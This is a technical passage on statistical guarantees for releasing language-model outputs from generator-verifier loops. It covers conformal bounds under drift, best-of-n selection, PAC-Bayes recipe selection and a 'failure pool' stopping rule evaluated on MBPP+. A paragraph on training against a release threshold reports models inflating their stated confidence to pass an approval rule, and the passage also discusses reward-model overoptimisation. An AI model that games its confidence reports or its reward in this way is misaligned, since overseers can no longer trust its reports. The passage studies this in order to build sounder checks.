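The test is practical for a language-model system as long as rerunning the rule only requires comparing stored scores. It does not apply to a generator that learns from earlier tasks, because its outputs depend on the order of the tasks and so are not exchangeable.

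### Changes with only a bound

When the system drifts for unknown reasons, no likelihood ratio is available. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each calibration point a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data, and bound the resulting loss of coverage:

loss of coverage ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + w_m d_m) / (1 + w₁ + … + w_m).

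Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole data sequence and the same sequence with point i and the new point swapped. If the points are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two points.

In an invented example, an operator has 100 calibration runs from each of the past four weeks, whose score distributions differ from the current one by 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%, from newest to oldest. With equal weights, coverage can fall by up to 5.0 percentage points, so a 10% error target guarantees only that the error rate is at most 15%. Halving the weight for each additional week of age reduces the possible loss to 3.4 points, but also reduces the effective sample size from 400 to about 265.

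If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and fixed weights do not reduce coverage. Wrongly estimated likelihood-ratio weights, by contrast, can break a guarantee that equal weights would have kept. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the fixed-weight bound from coverage to the expected value of other losses.

The operator can always apply fixed weights, but can rarely calculate the bound. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without the densities. Barber and colleagues show that the bound can use the distance between the residuals, or more generally the scores, which is usually much smaller than the distance between the full datasets. The operator must still assume a value for this distance, which means assuming how quickly the system drifts.

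The bound also becomes useless when the change is large. For best-of-32, the total variation distance between the scores of winners and those of single outputs is 0.87. With independent outputs, the bound then allows coverage to fall by 98 percentage points, and even for best-of-2 it allows 44. Fixed weights are therefore suitable for slow drift but not for selection.

### What happened to certificates after a change

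One of Balaji's experiments with certificates for maths problems shows what can happen when an operator makes no correction. Balaji took the verifiers and thresholds from GSM8K and applied them unchanged to the same models' answers on benchmarks of science questions, common sense, multi-step yes-or-no questions and logic puzzles. The error target was each model's own error rate on GSM8K.

Of the 72 combinations of model, benchmark and verifier, 45 involved a new benchmark on which the model's error rate was above the target. In 40 of these, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target, by up to 28 percentage points. It never exceeded the target in the 27 with an easier benchmark, but this is little evidence that the certificates work, because accepting every answer would also have met the target there.

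The error rate among accepted answers was typically 94% of the error rate among all answers, so the verifiers had lost almost all of their ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, OLMo-3-7B got 63% of the logic puzzles wrong, and 62% of the answers accepted by the probe's threshold were wrong, against a target of 34%. When an operator moves a system to new tasks, the error rate on a small labelled sample of those tasks is a better guide than the old certificate.

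The second experiment tested best-of-n on new GSM8K problems with two models. In each of 1,000 random splits, Balaji calibrated thresholds on single solutions to half of the problems, then applied them to the highest-scoring of up to 32 solutions to each of the others. The table shows the four model-verifier pairs that received a certificate in more than 2% of splits. Errors are given as multiples of the target, so 1.52 means 52% above it.

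| Model and verifier | Splits with a certificate | Accepted error, single solution | Accepted error, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 4.5% | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, token probabilities | 3.1% | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, token probabilities | 9.3% | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 13.6% | 0.70 | 0.69 |

For every pair, the error exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of all splits, which is below the permitted δ of 10%. This frequency is low because of abstention, as with the rare certificates described earlier, so an operator who monitored only the overall failure frequency would have missed the problem. The exact ratios are uncertain. The ratio of 1.25, for example, comes from about 31 overlapping splits.

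The exception in the last row is the only pair for which selection steadily improved accuracy as n grew. For several other verifiers, accuracy peaked at a small n and then declined. With the probe on Qwen3-4B, it fell by about 3 percentage points after n = 2.

Balaji also tested repeating the selection on the calibration problems as a remedy. This restored the guarantee, but at n = 32 three of the four pairs released at most 0.5% of answers on average. The Qwen3.5-4B probe's release rate rose from 9% to 22%, because best-of-32 had reduced that model's error rate to 12%, below its 16% target. Correct calibration therefore shows whether the selection works, but it cannot make a weak verifier useful.

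### Tuning on the calibration set

An engineer who tries several pipelines on the calibration set and keeps the best one is also selecting by a score, in this case measured accuracy. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call each complete pipeline a recipe. A recipe specifies the prompt, temperature, number of samples, verifier, stopping rule and every other setting that affects the output or the resources used to produce it.

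One experiment tested 25 recipes for gpt-4.1-mini on GSM8K, using 3,000 random calibration sets of 150 problems each. It selected the recipe with the fewest errors on each set and computed a standard 95% upper bound on that recipe's error rate. The selected recipe's error rate on the remaining problems exceeded this bound in 22.5% of the splits, rather than the nominal 5%. With only four or five recipes to choose from, the bound failed in 8% to 9% of splits. For recipes fixed in advance, it failed in 4.2% to 6.8% on average.

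The winners' measured error rates were 0.5 to 2 percentage points too low on average. This may not change which recipe an engineer picks, but it is enough to invalidate the stated confidence.

Li and Long correct for the selection with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of bound that charges more for choices that seemed less likely in advance. Before seeing any calibration data, the engineer assigns a prior weight P to each recipe, with the weights adding up to 1. The engineer may finally deploy one recipe or a random mixture Q of several. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every number of labelled examples m and every Q at once:

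kl(ê ‖ e) ≤ [KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√m · m(m + 1)/δ)] / m.

Here ê is the measured error rate and e is the true one. The function kl(ê ‖ e) = ê ln(ê/e) + (1 − ê) ln((1 − ê)/(1 − e)) measures how far apart they are. KL(Q ‖ P) is the penalty for selection. For a single recipe a with prior weight P(a), this penalty equals ln(1/P(a)), which is ln 4 for one of four equally weighted recipes.

In the main example, the engineer compares four recipes that take a majority vote over 1, 3, 5 or 9 answers from gpt-4.1-mini. The selected recipe uses five answers and has an error rate of 3.9% on 659 calibration problems. At δ = 5%, selecting among four recipes adds ln 4 = 1.4 to the other term, 19.9. Their sum divided by 659 is 0.0323. The largest e for which kl(0.039 ‖ e) stays within 0.0323 is 0.109, so the certified upper bound on the recipe's error rate is 10.9%. Its error rate on the held-out problems was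 3.9%.

Most of this gap comes from allowing the engineer to look at the results after every label and stop at any time, and very little comes from the choice among four recipes. A version of the bound for a sample size fixed in advance gives 6.6%, and the exact binomial bound with a Bonferroni correction for four recipes gives about 6%. Li and Long also report that an existing method based on betting arguments reaches 6.7% while allowing both selection and early stopping. These alternatives are therefore better choices for a short, fixed list of recipes.

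The PAC-Bayes bound is more useful for large or structured searches. In another test, Li and Long gave half of the prior weight to a trusted group of 67 recipes and divided the rest among experimental groups. As they increased the total from 337 recipes to 2,787, the bound for the best trusted recipe stayed at 19.9%. With equal weights for all recipes, it rose from 20.3% to 21.2%. They also prove that any valid method must incur a selection penalty of roughly ln M when it chooses among M interchangeable recipes and M is large relative to the sample.

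However, the prior has to cover the recipe the engineer finally chooses. A prompt written after reading the calibration failures has no prior weight unless the engineer set some aside for prompts not yet written. Spreading weight over all possible prompts makes the bound much looser. Even at one bit per character, roughly the information content of English, a particular 500-character prompt would have a prior weight of about e^−347, which would raise the bound in the example from 11% to about 51%. Labelling new problems is usually more practical.

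The bound also requires independent, labelled examples from the population the system will serve, so it would not have prevented the failures in Balaji's benchmark experiment. Agreement among a model's own answers cannot replace the labels. Li and Long found that a wrong answer received more votes than the correct one on 28% of MATH-500 problems for gpt-4.1-mini. Adding votes on such a problem makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

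Finally, the certificate bounds the error rate over all tasks, so for a recipe that can abstain it does not bound the selective error.

### Training against the score

Training the generator on the verifier's scores has a stronger effect than best-of-n, because it can make some outputs thousands of times more likely. Calibration outputs from the old generator then contain little information about the new one. Research in 2023 showed that optimising against a reward model first improves the true quality of outputs and later reduces it. By 2024, several groups had found that combining multiple reward models lessens this overoptimisation but does not eliminate it.

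A release threshold can create an incentive to inflate scores if training rewards the model for passing it. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse models that report their confidence and may act alone only if it is high enough. Suppose training penalises the squared difference between the reported confidence and the true chance of success, and adds a bonus of 0.04 whenever the report reaches 0.9. A model with a true chance of 0.75 then gains by reporting 0.9, because the penalty is only 0.0225. The same is true for any chance between 0.7 and 0.9. Lovén and colleagues prove that every approval rule based on reported confidence distorts the reports in some way, and they found the predicted inflation in an experiment with 540 best-of-n configurations.

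One recent approach to overoptimisation penalises unusual outputs. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on atypical responses, so its error serves as a measure of uncertainty. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward and selects the response with the highest result.

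They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 responses per question. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% with the reward model alone, then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks that they had not trained the predictor on, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with the reward model alone and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the combined score. With the uncertainty measure alone, it ended at 22.1%, which suggests that the reward model was of little use on those tasks.

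Yu and colleagues prove an advantage over ordinary best-of-n only in a simplified linear model. Their theorem compares the average quality of the selected responses and does not bound any error rate, so the adjusted score needs calibration like any other score. At n = 512, 200 labelled single outputs count as less than one effective observation under the weighting formula, so the operator would have to fix the penalty, repeat the full selection on new calibration prompts and label the selected responses.

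## Ranking scores against a pool of convincing failures

The methods so far need labels from the current system or a known relation between old and new scores. An operator of a release loop may have neither, because the generator reacts to its own history in unpredictable ways and nobody checks the answers after deployment. Cho and Sun's procedure, meant for this case, compares each live score with a failure pool, a fixed set of high scores that wrong outputs earned during calibration. It assumes only that live failures do not score better than those in the pool.

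### Building and using the pool

Before deployment, an engineer runs the generator on calibration tasks and records the verifier's score for every candidate. A stronger judge, too slow or expensive to use in deployment, then labels each candidate correct or wrong. The engineer keeps the highest scores among the wrong candidates, and these n scores form the pool.

In deployment, the evidence starts at 1, and the rule needs no further labels. At each step t, it does the following:

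1. It ranks the new score Sₜ against the pool: pₜ = (1 + number of pool scores at least as high) / (n + 1).
2. It converts pₜ into a factor f(pₜ), where f is a decreasing function with an area of at most 1.
3. It multiplies the evidence by this factor.
4. It releases the current candidate if the evidence has reached 1/α. Otherwise the run continues, and the system abstains at the step limit.

In the MBPP+ study, the calibration tasks produced 309 scores from wrong programs. Cho and Sun kept the top 55%, or 170 scores, of which 24 were perfect. A new perfect score would have a p-value of 25/310, or 8.1%, if ranked against all 309 scores, but has one of 25/171, or 14.6%, against the 170. Discarding the low-scoring failures raises the p-value of every high score by a factor of about 1.8. This provides a margin of safety, because live failures can reach a given high score up to 1.8 times as often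 as the calibration failures did.

Cho and Sun chose the cutoff on a separate set of tasks by computing p-values for wrong programs and checking how many were small. With the full pool, 42% of the p-values were 0.20 or less, about twice the share that valid p-values allow. The share fell to 22% when the pool kept only the top 65% of scores, and to 11% with the top 55%, the largest pool that passed the check.

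### The condition that replaces exchangeability

The p-value formula is the conformal one, but its justification is different. Cho and Sun assume that on an infeasible task, for every step t, every threshold s and every possible history,

P(Sₜ ≥ s | history, pool) ≤ (number of pool scores that are s or higher) / n.

This condition is called stochastic dominance. Because 24 of the pool's 170 scores are perfect, it means that the next candidate on an infeasible task has at most a 14.1% chance of a perfect score, even if the previous nine candidates all had one. The condition is one-sided, so live failures may score much lower than the pool, and their distribution may change from step to step. However, no failure may outscore the whole pool. A test pass rate meets this last requirement once the pool contains a perfect score, but an unbounded reward-model score may not.

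The proof that the p-values are valid is short. Take any level u between 1/(n + 1) and 1, and let k be the largest whole number for which (1 + k)/(n + 1) ≤ u. If pₜ ≤ u, at most k pool scores are as high as Sₜ, so Sₜ must lie strictly above the (k + 1)-th highest pool score. No more than k pool scores lie above that level, so by the dominance condition this happens with probability at most k/n. Since k ≤ (n + 1)u − 1,

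k/n ≤ u − (1 − u)/n ≤ u.

The probability that pₜ is at most u is therefore no more than u, whatever happened earlier in the run, so the factors can be multiplied. The product is an e-process on infeasible tasks, so by Ville's inequality it reaches 1/α with probability at most α.

The result holds for the specific pool the engineer has collected. Ordinary conformal p-values are valid only on average over reference sets. Bates and colleagues also construct adjusted p-values that are valid, with a chosen confidence, for the reference set at hand. They derive this property from independent draws, whereas Cho and Sun assume the property. Cho and Sun's guarantee therefore depends on the dominance condition, which is hard to verify for every history a generator might produce.

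### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that on an infeasible task, the probability of a release at any step is at most α. It does not limit wrong releases on feasible tasks, so an operator who cares about selective error needs the conversion bound given at the start.

The final evaluation had 30 infeasible and 148 feasible tasks. With α = 10%, the rule released a program on 114 of the feasible tasks, or 77%. The guarantee allows an average of three releases on the 30 infeasible tasks, so these make up at most 3/(3 + 114), or 2.6%, of all releases. None of the 114 programs released on feasible tasks was wrong. If the true share of wrong releases on feasible tasks is zero, the bound on selective error is also 2.6%. But with 114 correct programs out of 114, the 95% upper confidence limit on that share is 2.6%, and a true share that high would raise the bound to about 5%.

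One feasible task, Mbpp/643, shows the kind of error that the guarantee doesn't cover. The program has to decide whether a word contains the letter z anywhere except at its start or end. The generator alternated between correct programs, which passed all 30 visible tests, and wrong ones, which passed 29. After step 7, the evidence was 7.5. A wrong program at step 8 raised it to 8.9, and a correct one at step 9 raised it to 13.8. At α = 10%, the threshold is 10, so the rule released the correct program. At α = 12%, the threshold would have been 8.3, and the rule would have released the wrong program at step 8, which the guarantee allows.

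The engineer can reduce this risk by returning the highest-scoring candidate so far when the evidence reaches the threshold. The guarantee still holds because it limits how often the rule releases a candidate on infeasible tasks, not which one. On Mbpp/643, this change would have returned a correct program at either α.

### One task from start to finish

To convert p-values into factors, Cho and Sun use

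f(p) = c · min(p^(−η), M),

where η is called the betting exponent, M caps the size of a single factor, and c makes the area exactly 1. Without the cap, this is a standard family of conversions that Vovk and Wang describe. The main experiments use η = 0.7, and the reported evidence values match M = 10 and c = 0.406.

A perfect score has a p-value of 0.146, so it multiplies the evidence by 0.406 × 0.146^(−0.7), or 1.56. No candidate can get a larger factor with this pool, because 24 failures in it also passed all 30 visible tests. A score of 29/30 has a p-value of 0.216 and a factor of 1.19. Scores with p-values above about 0.28 reduce the evidence.

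Task Mbpp/598 is to write a program that recognises Armstrong numbers. A three-digit number is an Armstrong number if it equals the sum of the cubes of its digits, as with 153 = 1 + 125 + 27. The first candidate was wrong but passed 26 of the visible tests. All later candidates were correct and had perfect scores.

| Step | Visible tests passed | Correct | p-value | Factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
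| 1 | 26 of 30 | No | 0.298 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 30 of 30 | Yes | 0.146 | 1.56 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 30 of 30 | Yes | 0.146 | 1.56 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 30 of 30 | Yes | 0.146 | 1.56 | 3.59 |
| 5 | 30 of 30 | Yes | 0.146 | 1.56 | 5.60 |
| 6 | 30 of 30 | Yes | 0.146 | 1.56 | 8.73 |
| 7 | 30 of 30 | Yes | 0.146 | 1.56 | 13.62 |

At α = 10%, the evidence passes the threshold of 10 at step 7, and the rule releases a correct program. It would have released at step 5 with α = 20% and at step 8 with α = 5%.

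If every candidate gets a perfect score, the evidence passes 10, the threshold for α = 10%, at step 6. It passes the thresholds for α = 20% and α = 5% at steps 4 and 7. The average release steps on feasible tasks were close to these minimums, at 6.3 for α = 10%, 4.3 for α = 20% and 7.2 for α = 5%. In this study, the procedure therefore worked much like waiting for a fixed number of perfect scores, with the number determined by the pool and α.

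### Results on MBPP+

MBPP+ has 378 problems. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), a model-training paper that also uses MBPP+, the benchmark's automatically generated tests catch edge-case errors that the original tests miss. Cho and Sun kept the problems with at least 100 tests that the reference solution passes. For each problem, they used 100 of those tests, 30 visible and 70 hidden. A program counts as correct if it passes all 70 hidden tests, and a problem is infeasible if none of its ten candidate programs is correct. They divided the problems into three groups, one for the pool, one for choosing the cutoff and one for the final results.

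They compared the procedure with three other rules:

- The single-step rule uses the same pool but releases as soon as one p-value is at most α.
- The entropy rule releases when the model's average uncertainty about its next token falls to the level typical of correct calibration programs.
- The stability rule releases when the latest score is at least 0.8 and differs from the previous score by at most one visible test.

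| Rule | α | Releases on 30 infeasible tasks | Releases on 148 feasible tasks | Wrong releases on feasible tasks | Average release step, feasible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure pool with accumulated evidence | 20% | 1 | 119 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Failure pool with accumulated evidence | 10% | 0 | 114 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Failure pool with accumulated evidence | 5% | 0 | 110 | 1 | 7.2 |
| Single step | 20% | 2 | 147 | 4 | 1.4 |
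| Single step | 10% or 5% | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Entropy | – | 23 | 116 | 14 | 2.0 |
| Stability | – | 7 | 138 | 4 | 2.5 |

The entropy rule was unsafe here because 37 of its 139 releases were wrong. The stability rule was better, with 11 wrong out of 145, but its threshold of 0.8 is low for a verifier that many wrong programs nearly satisfy. Neither rule has an adjustable error target, so the comparison doesn't show how well a stricter version would have done.

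The single-step rule's p-value cannot fall below 0.146, so at α = 10% it never releases, however many perfect scores a run produces. The full procedure accumulates evidence by combining these scores, and it releases on 77% of feasible tasks. It still abstains on 34 tasks that the generator solved at least once.

The test included only 30 infeasible tasks, which limits the evidence for the error guarantee. With no releases on those tasks, the 95% upper bound on the false-release rate is 9.5%, which just supports the 10% target but cannot confirm the 5% one. The wrong release at α = 5% occurred on a feasible task, so it does not contradict the guarantee. It does show that a stricter α does not always produce a better program, because waiting longer can change which candidate the rule releases.

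The whole-run rule might have done better on this benchmark. At α = 20%, the single-step rule releases exactly when a run gets its first perfect score, so only two of the 30 infeasible runs had one. With 30 failed calibration runs like these, the whole-run rule at α = 10% would release any candidate with a perfect score, as in the worked case earlier. On these feasible tasks, it would have released 147 programs, four of them wrong, after an average of 1.4 candidates. The failure pool produced fewer errors, but it released less often and needed more than four times as many candidates per release. The failure pool's main advantage is that it does not require exchangeable runs, but this study did not test it on a changed population of tasks.

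### When the rule can release on feasible tasks

A rule that never releases would also satisfy the guarantee, so Cho and Sun prove a theorem about the release rate on feasible tasks. Define the gain of a step as

Zₜ = log f(pₜ) − log f(1),

which is zero for the worst possible p-value and increases as the p-value falls. The evidence is at least 1/α after T steps exactly when the total gain is at least

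A = log(1/α) − T · log f(1).

Now let B be a guaranteed amount of expected gain from correct candidates. More exactly, at each step one takes the expected gain from a correct candidate given the history, counting wrong candidates as zero, and the sum of these expectations over T steps must be at least B in every run. If B exceeds A, then

P(release within T steps | feasible) ≥ 1 − exp(−2(B − A)² / (T · Zmax²)),

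where Zmax is the gain at the smallest p-value the formula allows, 1/(n + 1). The proof shows that the total gain is unlikely to fall far below the sum of its conditional expectations. A better generator increases B by producing correct candidates more often, and a better verifier increases it by giving them scores that few failures reach.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for the main experiment. At α = 10% and T = 10, the required gain A is 11.32, but the gain from correct candidates averaged only 11.23. B can't be higher than this average, so the theorem's condition fails even though the rule released on 77% of feasible tasks. The average combines very different tasks. Many produced perfect scores at nearly every step, while others rarely did.

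The bound is weak even under ideal conditions. If all ten candidates were correct and had perfect scores, B would be 13.46 and the theorem would guarantee a release rate of only 16%, although the rule would always release at step 6. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what increases the release rate than for predicting it.

Cho and Sun also measured where the gain came from. On 109 of the 114 feasible tasks with a release, correct candidates alone produced enough gain to reach the threshold at some point in the run. The other five releases depended partly on high scores from wrong candidates, including the one on Mbpp/643. None of the 34 feasible tasks without a release had enough gain from correct candidates.

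The limit described earlier for two deployments with the same scores applies to every choice of f. If a rule meets its target, its release rate on feasible tasks is at most α plus the total variation distance between the records of feasible and infeasible tasks. A release rate of 77% at α = 10% therefore requires a distance of at least 0.67.

### Fewer tests and different bets

Cho and Sun repeated the experiment with fewer visible tests and with other betting exponents. The table gives the results at α = 10%. The number of perfect scores needed comes from the formula in the 30-test case and from the reported release steps in the 10-test and 20-test cases.

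| Visible tests | Exponent η | Perfect scores needed to release | Release rate, feasible tasks | False-release rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | More than 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.7 | 9 | 65% | 0% |
| 30 | 0.7 | 6 | 77% | 0% |
| 30 | 0.3 | 11 | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0.5 | 8 | 68% | 0% |
| 30 | 0.9 | 4 | 82% | 3% |

With fewer visible tests, more wrong programs pass them all, so a perfect score is weaker evidence. With 10 tests, even ten perfect scores in a row raise the evidence only to between 5 and 6. The rule can release at α = 20%, but only at the last step, and it did so on 63% of feasible tasks. At stricter targets it always abstained. An operator who sees constant abstention should check how many perfect scores the pool contains and how many perfect scores in a row a release would require.

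A higher exponent gives more weight to small p-values and speeds up release. With η = 0.9, the rule released on one of the 30 infeasible tasks, which is within the 10% target. With η = 0.3, ten perfect scores raise the evidence to 9.2, just short of the threshold, so the rule never releases. The engineer should do this calculation before deployment, because the proof holds only if the choice of exponent does not depend on the scores it will be applied to.

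The choice of f also affects how much the rule relies on the dominance condition. Vovk and Wang show that no valid conversion can give a factor above 1/p, which is 6.84 for a perfect score in the main experiment. An all-or-nothing bet reaches this limit by reducing the evidence to zero after any lower score. Two perfect scores at the start of a run would raise the evidence to 47, which is enough for a release even at α = 5%. If the condition holds exactly, this bet has the same guarantee as the one Cho and Sun used. Their milder bet requires six perfect scores for a release at α = 10%, which gives some protection if failures repeat high scores more often than the condition permits.

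### Whether the experiment tested adaptation

The procedure is designed for generators that respond to earlier scores, but the generator in this study probably did not. Cho and Sun describe ten candidates produced one after another and do not mention showing the model its earlier programs or their test results. On feasible tasks, the share of correct programs stayed between 81% and 86% at every step, with no upward trend. A model that saw which tests had failed would normally improve, at least over the first few attempts.

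The overall success rate also fits independent sampling. About 69% of the programs were correct, averaged over all steps and all 178 tasks. *ExecRepoBench* (2024), a study of code completion, reports 71.7% for the same model on MBPP+ with a single attempt. The two figures come from different selections of problems and tests, so the match is only approximate. On Mbpp/643, the model followed a perfect first program with three wrong ones, which would be odd if it had known the first score.

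If the candidates were independent samples, the experiment tested repeated checking and persistent errors but not a generator that learns to satisfy the visible tests. Such a generator's wrong programs might get perfect scores more often at later steps, whereas the pool's scores come from attempts made without feedback. An engineer whose generator uses feedback should build the pool from the same feedback loop, including its late steps.

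*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) did test a loop with real feedback. The system designs proteins over 30 rounds, and in each round after the first, half of the new candidates build on the previous round's highest-scoring design. The method also bounds the expected share of wrong designs among those it accepts, which is closer to what a user wants to know than a bound for infeasible tasks. But it needs labelled runs that are exchangeable with the live one, and the failure pool was meant to avoid that assumption.

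## Testing the assumption behind the failure pool

The failure pool's guarantee depends on the dominance condition, which limits how often a candidate on an infeasible task can reach each score. This limit must hold for every task and after every possible history. Cho and Sun do not test the condition in this form, but their published scores, p-values and release steps are enough to calculate whether it holds. It is false for at least one task in their experiment.

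### A wrong program that keeps its score

On Mbpp/74, the pattern-matching task described at the start, all ten candidates were wrong and each passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. That score has a p-value of 0.216, so every candidate multiplied the evidence by 1.185, and the run ended with evidence of 5.47. Cho and Sun present this as a safe abstention because the evidence stayed below 10, the threshold at α = 10%. But it would have reached 10 at step 14 if the generator had kept producing programs with the same score.

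At α = 20%, the threshold is 5, and this run passes it at step 10. The rule's only false release at that α was also at step 10, so it must have been on Mbpp/74. The same program accounts for the false releases with the more aggressive betting exponent of 0.9. I calculate that it crosses the thresholds for α = 20% and α = 10% at steps 6 and 9, respectively, which are the steps of the only false releases Cho and Sun report for these settings.

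A p-value of 0.216 is 37/171, so 36 of the 170 pool scores are 29/30 or higher. Under the condition, a candidate scores that high at most 21.2% of the time, whatever came before. Ten such scores in a row therefore have a probability of at most 0.212¹⁰, or about 1 in 5.5 million. Across 30 infeasible tasks, the chance of seeing such a run is still below 1 in 180,000.

This can happen even if the candidates do not influence one another. The history includes the task, so the condition must hold for each infeasible task separately, even at the first step. A task that leads the model to make the same mistake on every attempt violates the condition, even if the attempts are independent samples, as they probably were here.

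The experiment with only 10 visible tests contains more runs of this kind. At α = 20%, the rule released on 9% of infeasible tasks, always at step 10. Reaching the threshold at that step takes ten high scores. Under the condition, each score that high has at most a 24% chance of occurring, so the chance of ten in a row is at most about 1 in 2 million.

None of these false-release rates exceeded its target. The condition is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary, so a rule can meet its target on a benchmark where the condition fails. In that case, only the benchmark results support the rule, because the proof assumes the condition.

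A wrong program that passes every visible test is more dangerous than the one on Mbpp/74. The rule releases it as quickly as it releases a correct program, because both get the same scores.

### Why a check on pooled scores misses it

Suppose a workload has two types of infeasible task. On 12% of them, the generator writes a wrong program with a perfect visible score at every step. On the other 88%, no candidate passes more than a few tests. Across all infeasible tasks, 12% of candidates at each step have perfect scores. This is below the 14.1% that the condition allows, so a check that pools the scores finds no violation.

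At α = 5%, the rule still releases on every stuck task by step 7, so the false-release rate is 12%. A stricter target only delays the releases, to step 9 at α = 2%.

The damage could be larger in longer runs. With Cho and Sun's betting function, any score with a p-value below about 0.276 increases the evidence, so a program that repeatedly gets such a score is eventually released at any α. Up to about 28% of infeasible tasks could stay at such scores without a pooled check detecting it.

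Cho and Sun chose their pool with a check of this type, on 88 scores from 10 infeasible tasks. Ten of the scores (11.4%) were perfect, but Cho and Sun do not report which tasks these came from. The rule would be safe on these tasks if each had one perfect score, but if all ten came from a single task, it would release a wrong program on one task in ten, even at α = 5%.

Knowing this would help, but ten tasks are too few to settle it. Even if none of them were stuck, the 95% upper limit on the share of stuck tasks would be 26%. The 88 scores make the sample look larger than it is, because scores from the same task are so similar.

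The final evaluation is more informative because it counts runs. At α = 5%, the rule made no false releases on 30 infeasible tasks, which gives the 95% upper limit of 9.5% mentioned earlier. If 12% of infeasible tasks had been stuck at a perfect score, 30 tasks would have produced no false releases only 2% of the time, so the share on MBPP+ is probably lower. A share of 8%, which would still exceed the 5% target, would have produced none 8% of the time.

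An engineer needs 59 infeasible tasks without a false release to confirm that target with 95% confidence. In this study, 30 of 178 tasks were infeasible. At that rate, finding 59 would take about 350 tasks, nearly the whole benchmark of 378.

### Scores above the pool's maximum

Under the dominance condition, live failures can score much lower than those in the pool, but none can outscore every failure in the pool. This second requirement is stricter than exchangeability, under which a new failure can outscore all n reference failures with probability 1/(n + 1).

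With 170 reference scores in the pool, one independent failure from the same continuous distribution has a 0.6% chance of outscoring all of them. With ten such failures, the chance that at least one does is 10/180, or 5.6%. Live failures can therefore violate the condition even when they come from the same distribution as the pool.

This matters most for reward models with unbounded scores, especially if the generator revises its output to raise the score. A wrong output that scores higher than every failure in the pool gets the largest possible factor, 4.06 with Cho and Sun's settings. Two such outputs in a row bring the evidence to 16.5, which is enough for a release at α = 10%, and a third is enough at α = 5%. Discarding low-scoring failures from the pool does not help, because it doesn't change the maximum score.

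The fixed pool causes errors even when no score is extreme. Suppose an engineer keeps all 170 reference failures, and the live failures are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. The expected factor per step depends on which 170 scores the engineer happened to collect. Its calculated average across pools is 0.99, with a standard deviation of about 0.065. Roughly one pool in six has an expected factor of 1.055 or more, which compounds to 1.7 over ten steps and about 14 over fifty.

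The adjusted p-values of Bates and colleagues solve this part of the problem. They are independent of one another once the reference set is fixed, so the engineer can multiply the resulting factors. However, they reduce power somewhat, require live scores that are independent of the earlier ones, and do not help with stuck runs.

Capping the scores is a simpler way to handle the maximum. The engineer picks a level that, for example, 24 of the 170 pool scores reach, and treats all scores at or above it as equal. The condition then requires only that live failures reach the cap at most 14.1% of the time, as with perfect pass rates on MBPP+. But an outstanding candidate then provides no more evidence than one that barely reaches the cap, so releases take longer.

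### What the drift bound covers

Cho and Sun anticipate that the condition may fail slightly. Their example sets the largest factor, M, to 1 in the earlier bound, α(1 + Mε)ᵀ, so an error of ε per step multiplies α by at most (1 + ε)ᵀ. But if no factor exceeds 1, the evidence never rises above its starting value, and the rule can never release.

The published evidence values imply M = 4.06. For pass rates with the MBPP+ pool, no factor can exceed 1.56, so 1.56 can replace M. The table shows the resulting bounds for α = 5% and ten steps.

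| Error per step, ε | Bound with M = 4.06 | Bound with M = 1.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| 2% | 10.9% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 32% | 10.6% |
| 10% | Over 100% | 21% |

These bounds are useful if the errors are small after every history, but stuck runs produce large errors after some histories. Once a program is certain to repeat its perfect score, ε is at least 0.48, no matter which valid distribution the analyst uses for comparison. Even with M = 1.56, the bound then exceeds 100% by step 6. Since ε covers the worst history, this is true even if only 1% of infeasible tasks are stuck.

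A cruder bound works better for such errors. If the condition fails on a share r of infeasible tasks and holds on the rest, the false-release rate is at most r + (1 − r)α. In the invented workload, with r = 12% and α = 5%, the bound is 16.4% and the true rate is 12%. The engineer has to estimate r from labelled runs, because it can't be estimated from pooled scores.

### Changing the pool or the count

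Each task has ten candidates, so the 24 perfect scores in the MBPP+ pool could come from as few as three tasks. One possible fix is to keep only one wrong candidate per task, chosen at random, so that no single task can dominate the pool. If the tasks are exchangeable, the score of a randomly chosen wrong candidate from a new task then has a valid p-value.

This repair makes a single look valid, but it doesn't address a live run that repeats its score. It also shrinks the pool. The 309 wrong programs behind the MBPP+ pool came from at least 31 tasks. If they came from only 31, the smallest possible p-value would rise from 1/171 to 1/32.

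Another repair is to update the evidence only when a candidate differs from all earlier ones. A generator then can't get a release by submitting the same text ten times. But a language model can easily write the same mistake in many ways, so the engineer would have to compare what the programs do, counting two programs as one candidate if they return the same outputs on a large set of inputs.

But correct programs also return the same outputs, so merging candidates that behave alike would count the nine correct programs on Mbpp/598, the Armstrong-number task, only once, and the evidence would stop at 1.48. The rule releases on both feasible and stuck tasks because candidates that behave alike keep getting the same high score, so merging them removes both kinds of release.

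Using new visible tests at each step would make the repeats more informative. A wrong program that fails 10% of all possible tests passes 30 new ones only 4% of the time, so it would rarely get two perfect scores in a row. This approach requires many tests and offers little protection against rare errors. A program that fails 1% of possible tests passes 30 new ones 74% of the time, and the rule would usually still release it within ten steps.

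### Calibrating the evidence of whole runs

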